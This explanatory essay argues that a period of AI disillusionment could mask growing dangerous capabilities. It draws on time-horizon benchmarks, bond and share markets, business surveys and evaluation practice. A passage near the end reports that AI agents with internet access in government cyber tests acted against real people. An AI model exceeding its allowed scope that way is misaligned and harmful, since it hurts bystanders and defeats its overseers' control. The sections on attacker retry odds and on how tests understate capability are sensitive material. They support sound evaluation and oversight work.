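# How a period of AI disillusionment could mask continuing growth in dangerous capabilities

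## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

AI disillusionment is a lasting fall in what investors, the public or officials expect of artificial intelligence. Funding for AI research and confidence in it fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. Confidence dipped more briefly in the late summer of 2024, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and in November 2026, when the shares of AI companies fell steeply.

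Some writers on AI policy worry that a longer slump could weaken public oversight. Officials who decide that AI was oversold may drop plans to regulate it or stop paying the people who test it. Meanwhile, AI systems may get better at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, so the danger would grow while fewer people were looking for it. How likely that is depends on how closely expectations of AI follow what it can do.

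### Models, agents and dangerous capabilities

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are programs that developers train on huge quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the text well. Further training makes it able to follow instructions, answer questions and write code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, released or not. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify, so nobody can recall it.

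On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in software called scaffolding, which gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to it and lets it try again, sometimes alongside other agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models or agents.

Capability here means what a model can do when used competently, whether or not anyone profits from it. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorts the dangers of very powerful AI into five groups: systems that act against people's wishes, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. The worry about disillusionment mostly concerns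 the first two, because a government can prevent those harms only if it knows in time what the models can do. Few of the skills involved are harmful in themselves. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an intruder break in.

### Four things that "boom" runs together

People who speak of an AI boom, or of its end, may have any of four things in mind.

| | What it is | One gauge of it |
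|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | What investors, the public and officials expect of AI at a given moment | The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips |
| Investment | The money that companies and governments put into chips, data centres and research | Yearly spending on data centres |
| Capability | What models can do when someone competent sets them to a task | The time horizon of the best model |
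| Commercial return | What companies earn by selling or using AI | Revenue from AI software |

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5's time horizon as about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

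Investor sentiment can fall while AI capabilities keep improving. Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026 despite strong earnings. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, attributes the fall to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, tighter credit, votes against new data centres and doubts whether AI spending could last. On the last day of that fall, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evidence that models were improving fast, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

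Capability can also grow while sentiment is poor. In September 2024 the columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote, in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024), that companies which had rushed into AI were struggling to find it useful. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives the best model of that month a horizon of 6.2 hours. GPT-5 reached 14.5 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 37.7 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore rose sixfold in 17 months, during which sentiment dipped twice. These figures are less certain than METR's, because a language model estimated how long people would need and nobody timed them.

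Investment tends to lag behind sentiment. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) recounts how, after the British railway bubble burst in the 19th century, railway companies used the capital they had already raised to finish laying the track. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects something similar for AI, arguing in *Bubble Politics* (2025) that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing capacity.

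Commercial return can change at a different pace from capability. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in a Vox newsletter in August 2024 that electricity took decades to get from invention to wide adoption. Return can also rise with little change in capability. Leicht interprets GPT-5 as OpenAI's decision to improve the product and earn more from roughly the abilities it already had.

### The argument, and what would refute it

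With these four things apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Sentiment can fall for reasons other than capability.
2. Tests show less than models can do.
3. Capability keeps rising when money and attention fall.
4. Governance, meaning the laws, regulators, testing bodies and company rules that limit harm from AI, weakens when sentiment falls.

Therefore dangerous capability can grow while oversight shrinks.

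The conclusion would follow even without the premise about tests, but that premise explains why the mistake would last. If evaluators' tests underestimated capabilities, the people best placed to contradict the public mood would have little evidence against it.

One clear case is enough to show that sentiment can fall on its own, and such cases have a plausible explanation. Leicht observes that nobody can invest in AI progress as such. Investors buy chips, data centres and shares in particular companies, and many of these purchases are bets against one another. If model developers keep most of the profit, the firms that build products on their models do badly, and vice versa. As it becomes clear who will profit, some companies' shares collapse, however good the models are. Amodei, whose company has an obvious interest in the claim, describes public opinion as swinging every few months between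 despair and excitement while capability rises smoothly.

The premise would be false if sentiment regularly slumped after a measured stall, with scores on hard tests already flat by the time share prices fell and press coverage turned negative. A weaker finding, for example that nine slumps in ten reflected a real stall, would damage the argument almost as much, because officials mostly see the slump and would usually be right to relax.

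The premise about tests depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the best methods available at the time could have got from the same model. METR uses a small practice set to pick a scaffold for each model before it runs the real test, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

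Refuting this premise would require independent teams with far more time, money and tooling to keep failing to get more out of a model than its first testers did. Some critics think instead that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for AI on real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Both criticisms could be correct, because a test made of tidy, self-contained tasks may overrate a model as an employee and still underrate it as a tool for intruders, who choose their own target and need to succeed only once.

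Capability could keep rising through a slump in two ways. The first is post-release gain, the capability people add to an existing model through new scaffolding, new prompting or light further training, at a small fraction of the cost of a new model. The second is more efficient training, which can offset budget cuts by raising effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of current methods. If budgets fall by half while methods become twice as efficient, effective compute stays the same. The premise would fail if time horizons flattened soon after a real fall in spending, or if researchers could trace nearly all past gains to bigger training budgets. The dips in mood in 2024 and 2025 are a poor test of the premise because spending kept growing through both.

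On governance, Amodei describes politics swinging from alarm about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 to enthusiasm about AI opportunity in 2025 and 2026, and considers the world much closer to real danger after the swing than before it. This is decent evidence that oversight shifts with political mood, but weak evidence for the premise as stated, because officials lost interest in risk while expectations of AI were high. The premise would be wrong if governments adopted at least as many safety rules after a slump as before it, perhaps because a poorer industry had less influence over them.

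### A masked interval in numbers

The masked interval is the time between when a dangerous capability first exists and when the responsible institutions act on it. It matters more the faster capability grows in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of six months, eighteen months of inattention contain three doublings, enough to raise the length of task a model can manage from two hours to sixteen.

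Suppose that a certain kind of network intrusion takes a skilled person 16 hours, and that the best models have a horizon of four hours when interest lapses. The horizon doubles every six months, so it reaches 16 hours at month 12. Officials start paying attention again at month 18, when the horizon is 32 hours, and need another year to put a rule into force. By then the horizon is 128 hours. The masked interval lasts 18 months, from month 12 to month 30. Inattention accounts for six of those months and ordinary lawmaking for the other 12.

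The doubling time is the most important number here, and estimates of it differ. METR (2026) gives about seven months for its original data from 2019 to 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 4.8 months, with a margin of error from 3.8 to 5.8.

| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months (a hypothetical slump that halves the six-month pace) | 2.8-fold |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 5.9-fold |
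| 6 months (the worked example) | 8-fold |
| 4.8 months (WeirdML) | 13.5-fold |

The growth factor is more reliable than the horizons themselves. GPT-5's horizon is more than six times as long on WeirdML as on METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times restored. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Readers can therefore get a fair estimate of how much the horizons would grow during an eighteen-month lapse, but not of the month in which a given attack would become feasible.

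A model with a 16-hour horizon still cannot do every 16-hour task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the arithmetic applies much better to computer intrusion than to biology. Models are also worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

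The pace may be increasing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a METR assessment from early November 2026, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a six-month doubling time fell to three months, there would be a 64-fold rise over the same eighteen months.

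Even people who follow AI closely can lag behind its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls guessing that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

### Who has argued this, and where they differ

Versions of the argument have circulated since at least May 2024, when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described how a crash in AI shares would affect people who work on AI safety. He thought such a crash was quite possible even if capability kept advancing. Option prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year, and he suggested that a single year in which AI revenues failed to double might be enough to set off a sell-off. He expected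 the loss of capital to modestly delay very powerful AI, and donors to safety work, many of whom hold AI shares, to have less to give. He also expected people who had warned about AI to look like alarmists for a while, which would make new policy harder to pass for some years.

Piper took up the question three months later, when commentators were asking whether generative AI was a bust. She advised policymakers to consider whether investors' bets would pay off separately from where the technology was heading. She expected many people to conclude from a disappointing generation of models that AI safety had never been needed, although the case for AI safety was older than the boom and did not depend on it.

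Leicht is more confident than Todd that progress would survive a crash. He thinks leading developers would lose some value, some computing power and a little talent, but many of their researchers are there out of conviction. He worries about frontier AI's expert advocates, who earned their standing by predicting faster progress than others did. A crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if the technical trend had not changed. He expects damage to the credibility of those experts, of policies that promote AI and of policies against catastrophic risk, and to the defences against anti-AI populism. A populist crackdown would mean more regulation, which complicates the premise that governance weakens. But that regulation might well target jobs and data centres and do little about intrusion tools or pathogens. Leicht also allows that a small crash could help if officials learned from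 it to judge frontier AI by something other than the latest consumer product.

Many people who worry about AI would welcome a slowdown as a chance to prepare. A September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether they could use that time with less money and credibility, and with critics who would treat every failed forecast as proof of a moral panic.

Much of the disagreement between Todd and Leicht is about how much a crash would slow the models' improvement, and the table above gives a sense of how much that matters. A slump that lengthened the doubling time from six months to twelve would slow progress much more than the modest amount Todd has in mind, yet capability would still nearly triple in eighteen months. Whether society benefited from the slowdown would depend on how much its own preparations had slowed.

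### The hype cycle

Much talk about AI disillusionment borrows from the hype cycle, a curve on which the research firm Gartner places new technologies. The curve has five phases: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. On this picture, a slump is a stage that technologies pass through on the way to success, and an official who relaxes during the trough has simply relaxed too soon. Gartner places a technology on the curve using stock-market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. These are all signs of confidence, so the curve mainly measures sentiment.

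It is also a poor guide to what happens next. The Economist followed technologies through Gartner's charts, extending work that the investor Michael Mullany had published in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Perhaps a fifth of them went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Cloud computing and solar power spread without any comparable slump. Six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough never recovered. The data are impressionistic, since they rest on Gartner's judgment of the mood, but one of the firm's own analysts concedes in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some technologies enter the trough and never come out.

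So the worry about AI can't rest on the claim that technologies always bounce back. By The Economist's count, people who gave up on a technology in the trough were right more often than not, at least about whether it would catch on. *Worth Reading* (2020), from the networking site ipSpace.net, summarises one of Mullany's lessons as being that many technologies simply die while others "make progress when nobody is looking". The Economist's figure of six in ten includes both kinds if neither found a market, so it doesn't show how many kept improving.

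## What share prices and everyday use say about capability

Investors have money at stake, so they have good reason to find out how capable AI is. Anyone who knows that the models are better or worse than others suppose can profit by trading on it. Share prices therefore reflect the combined knowledge of thousands of people, many of them better informed than any official. If those prices collapse, the natural conclusion is that AI has disappointed the people who were watching it most closely, and the premise that sentiment can fall for reasons other than capability looks like wishful thinking.

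A crash in AI share prices is some evidence that AI progress has stalled, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often prices crash for other reasons. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of a stall. If a crash is 60% likely after a stall and 30% likely while progress continues, seeing a crash should raise the official's estimate to 33%. If a crash were only 5% likely while progress continued, seeing one should raise the estimate to 75%.

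### Interest rates as a forecast

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose that real interest rates, the returns on loans or bonds after inflation, follow expectations of AI more closely than share prices do. They consider two extreme outcomes, in which AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher return, so either expectation should raise long-term real rates.

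The simplest textbook version is r = ρ + δ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 13%.

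Few investors are certain of either outcome, and a modest probability has only a small effect on long-term bond yields. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a 30-year bond will be useless to her when it pays out, because she will be dead or too rich for the money to matter. She will pay about 10% less for it, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points. Interest rates could reveal a widespread conviction that transformative AI was coming, but if investors put the chance at only 10%, the effect would be hard to distinguish from everything else that moves rates.

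When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Rates have risen since. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, puts US 30-year real yields at about 3%, close to their highest in 18 years. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February 2026 comes from higher real rates, not higher expected inflation.

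Higher bond yields don't mean investors now expect transformative AI, because buyers demand higher yields to absorb a large supply of bonds, whatever they think of the models. Technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of this rate have risen about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around important AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise,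 and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and also found that yields fell. Yields on some government bonds dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, this means investors reacted oddly to good news about AI, by expecting slightly slower growth or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, such as AI's gains going to wealthy households that save much of their income. Good AI news may also make US government debt look safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James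 Paron, also questions the pessimistic interpretation.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. A model's performance made no clear difference. If bond investors were responding to these releases at all, they seem to have cared more about who could use a model than about how good it was.

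Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods or goods that nobody could buy before, and someone who expects a cure for ageing might save more to afford it. Other critics doubt that people who fear extinction would spend much more, because if disaster is possible but not certain, it makes sense to plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen.

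Two episodes in late 2026 show how hard it is to interpret interest rates. In mid-October, ten-year US yields fell 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two bad inflation reports. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) links the fall to worries about AI. Three weeks later, AI shares fell sharply, but long-term yields barely moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that government deficits had been keeping yields high all along.

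Officials could learn little about dangerous capability from even a perfect market forecast of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues define their outcomes as economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction. A model could help criminals shut down hospitals while the economy grew at 2% a year, and investors would still be right to dismiss both outcomes.

### What a share price measures

Share prices are even harder to interpret. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, and investors discount those profits, valuing a dollar in ten years at less than a dollar today. If the company's payouts grow at a steady rate, a share is worth next year's payout per share divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. For example, if investors expect a payout of $5 a share next year, growing 4% a year after that, and use a discount rate of 8%, the share is worth $125.

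| What changes | Value of the share | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $125 | |
| Higher interest rates lift the discount rate to 9% | $100 | 20% |
| A price war cuts expected growth to 2% | $83 | 33% |
| Both | $71 | 43% |

No model gets worse in any of these cases. A price war would let more people afford capable models, including people with bad intentions. Debt adds to the pressure on the big technology companies. Robertson quotes the analyst Matt King, who expects them to use up their cash, turn to borrowing and then suffer from higher real interest rates. Chow and colleagues reject share prices as a gauge for similar reasons. They show that faster growth could lower share prices, because the accompanying rise in interest rates might outweigh the larger profits.

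Shares can also fall because AI looks too capable. *Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco, describes how investors in early 2026 stopped worrying that AI was overhyped and started worrying that it could automate whole industries. Shares in financial services, property brokerage and freight companies dropped sharply.

The fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025 is the clearest case of a crash set off by progress. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and coding tests, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips. The fall wiped out nearly $600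 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. For people worried about misuse, the release meant that a strong model was now cheap to run and could not be recalled.

OpenAI had started this line of progress four months earlier with o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, against 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. This was arguably the larger advance, because it opened up a new way to improve models, yet Nvidia's shares rose only about 2% on the day o1-preview was released. Some investors may have expected o1, and prices respond only to surprises. But DeepSeek's low training cost shouldn't have been a surprise either, since the company had published the figure a month before the crash.

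A crash in AI shares would still reflect something real about the technology if it happened because customers had tried the products and given up on them, so customers' reports matter.

### What companies report about returns

The best-known figure on business returns comes from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which claimed in 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The project's researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Law Gazette said the study was "credited with wiping a trillion dollars" off AI shares that week.

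The claim was much weaker than the headlines suggested. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Kevin Werbach (2025), a business-school professor, describes reading the document several times without being able to work out where the 95% came from. The nearest match was a finding that organisations had successfully implemented 5% of custom-built AI tools. The study counted a tool as successful only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that fell short could still have paid for itself. A study rarely moves a market by itself, and GPT-5 had a cool reception in the same month. But if the study contributed to the sell-off, investors were reacting to a number with almost no visible support.

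McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June. About 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier. Yet 44% said their organisation was scaling AI up across the business, compared with 38% the year before, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. These are respondents' impressions, not audited accounts, and a manager may struggle to say how much of a year's profit came from AI.

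About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to US Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bureau surveys far more firms than McKinsey does, and it asks about recent use, which people can answer more reliably than questions about profit. But the figures don't show how much each firm uses AI, so a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs a thousand agents.

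The best time horizon on the WeirdML benchmark more than doubled between roughly mid-2025 and mid-2026, but an official who relied on the profit figures would have thought that little had changed. Although the lack of return is real, it partly reflects how slowly companies reorganise. McKinsey found that nearly three-quarters of the respondents who gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. A criminal working alone can use AI without reorganising a company.

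### Reliability for business and for harm

Businesses and attackers also need different levels of reliability. An AI agent that handles insurance claims for a company might have to get twenty steps right on each claim. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it will handle only 36% of claims correctly (0.95²⁰), and the company would be justifiably disappointed. To handle nine claims in ten correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

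If an attacker's agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each try, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. Fourteen tries are enough for a better-than-even chance. If the break-in takes twenty steps, the agent needs to get each one right only 86% of the time to have that 5% chance. The attacker can therefore use an agent much less reliable than the one the insurer rejected.

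The insurer could retry too if it knew which attempts had gone wrong, but it often can't find out without paying someone to check every claim. An intruder usually knows at once when an attack has worked, and the failures harm somebody else more than they harm the intruder.

This reasoning fails when the tries aren't independent. A 5% success rate might mean that the agent always breaks into one network in twenty and never into the others, in which case a hundred tries against a well-defended network would achieve nothing. Real cases often fall between these extremes. If the agent can't break into half of all targets and has a 10% chance per try against the rest, the average is still 5% per try, but a hundred tries against a randomly chosen target succeed only about half the time.

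Detection also reduces an attacker's odds. If each failed try carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in falls from 99% to 34%. Difficulty repeating attempts can have the same effect. Software attempts are easy to repeat, whereas each failed attempt to grow a pathogen may use up weeks of work and materials that are hard to buy. The contrast between business use and attacks is therefore strongest for computer intrusion against many poorly watched targets, and much weaker for biological weapons.

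### The case that disappointment is accurate

Some critics think the disappointed customers have judged the technology correctly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that developers who used similar methods and data were bound to face price wars, and that profits remain elusive three years on. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He also considers the models unreliable and poor at following instructions, and points to companies that have rehired people after extravagant claims about AI. He thinks the fall in AI shares in November 2026 was overdue.

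Marcus has a strong case on costs and competition. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, which is a reason not to rely on his forecasts or the market's to predict when a turning point will come. But most of his argument is about whether the industry can earn back its investment, and he could be right about that even if dangerous capabilities keep growing steadily. He allows that reliability may be improving and doubts only that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are spending.

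Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they expect the last stage to take decades. A model's bar exam score is a poor guide to how well it would do a lawyer's job. Their account explains why returns lag behind test scores without anyone being mistaken. To limit misuse, they favour strengthening the defences around the model, such as email filters against phishing, over restricting the model itself. Whether those defences can keep up depends partly on how fast capability grows, so a government that followed their advice would still need to measure that growth.

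METR ran the most careful experiment supporting the view that AI was overrated. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and it randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was probably real for this group, though its size was uncertain.

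The trial also weakens some of the evidence for AI's usefulness. If experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders their own work, the 80% of McKinsey's respondents who reported personal gains may be wrong too. METR (2026) considered the same problem in its own survey, where the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of AI's value to their work than any other group.

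In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR tested 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished their tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger the speed-up was. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools.

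Tests on paid work provide more up-to-date evidence. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept it as at least as good. The index is therefore much closer to everyday use than most benchmarks.

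| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise between the first two dates came from better scaffolding, including a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it improved. The center's human judges were stricter than the AI model it tried in their place. They accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the model passed 17.9%.

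In November, the best agent still produced worse work than a professional on almost three projects in five, so clients had reason to be disappointed. But the success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and AI shares were falling steeply in the month of the highest score. Although critics were right to call the agents of October 2025 nearly useless for this kind of work, that judgment was badly out of date a year later.

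The index measures commercial work, so it does not directly estimate what a model could do for an intruder. It also complicates forecasts based on time horizons, because the center found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. Agents could finish some long coding jobs within minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

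## The elicitation gap: how tests can show less than a model can do

Benchmark scores and time horizons follow capability more closely than share prices do, but they also depend on how testers run the model. A poor prompt or a short time limit can make a capable model look harmless. Officials who rely on test results rather than market sentiment may therefore still underestimate the danger.

### Three scores for one model

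Suppose a developer releases a model and never changes it. Three scores on the same test then describe what it can do:

- **M** is the score that testers measured at release.
- **E** is the best score anyone could have reached at release with the methods of that day.
- **L** is the score people reach later, with methods invented since.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers measure and the score that could have been reached at the time. The post-release gain is the further increase made possible by later methods. In an invented example, a test consists of 100 network intrusions, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 40 of them. The testers measure 30, but a better-funded team could have reached 50 in the same week. Two years later, people with new scaffolding reach 65. The elicitation gap is 20 points and the post-release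 gain is 15. The model was already over the limit when it was released, but the testers didn't detect this. If the better-funded team could have reached only 35, the developer would have been right to release the model without the extra safeguards, and only later methods would have taken it past 40.

Nobody can observe E directly. Each fair run gives a lower bound, because the model can do at least what it has just done. A later team can raise that bound, provided it uses only methods that existed at release. E also depends on spending, so any claim about it must specify a budget, such as what a criminal gang could afford. A faulty test can make M higher than E by counting successes that don't reflect the model's ability.

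### Prompts, tools and faulty tests

Some failures have little to do with the model. The prompt may not explain how to submit an answer, or the scaffold may cut off a long file that the agent needs to read. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls such failures spurious and tells testers to correct every one by patching it, rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. For failures with no obvious fix, METR advises testers to try to reduce them beforehand on practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected in the real test. It also warns that some fixes help on one set of tasks but may cause problems on another.

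METR (2024) proposes judging whether testers have done enough by asking whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. Under its protocol, someone also reads the record of every run that fell short of full marks to find out whether the model or the test was at fault. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

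METR acknowledges that its approach will overestimate a model's abilities if testers mistake real failures for spurious ones. Flaws in a test can also make a model look either less or more capable than it is, since a crash can spoil a successful attack and a model may have memorised the answers to a task during training.

Testers may also have to withhold tools that an attacker would use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and resumed most testing around the start of October. The controls were sensible, but attackers don't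 work under them, so the safer tests may understate what a model could do with full access.

### Computing time per attempt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use on each attempt, to keep costs down. For years the cap made little difference, because agents got stuck long before they reached it.

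AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, dates the change to about November 2025. Recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling added five points, for example, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 22 points.

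An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attacker with one target could easily afford that. It is harder for testers to afford, because they need to run many tasks several times each to get a reliable score.

AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, translated the effect into time horizons, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. On self-contained hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold difference represents about 13 months of progress, so an official who saw only the low-budget figure would be more than a year behind. The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because the longest task in AISI's set, as of May 2026, took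 people 12 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast capability seems to grow. AISI found that the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If low-budget tests showed horizons doubling every six months, a trend 60% steeper would have them doubling in less than four. Over eighteen months, horizons would then grow 28-fold instead of 8-fold.

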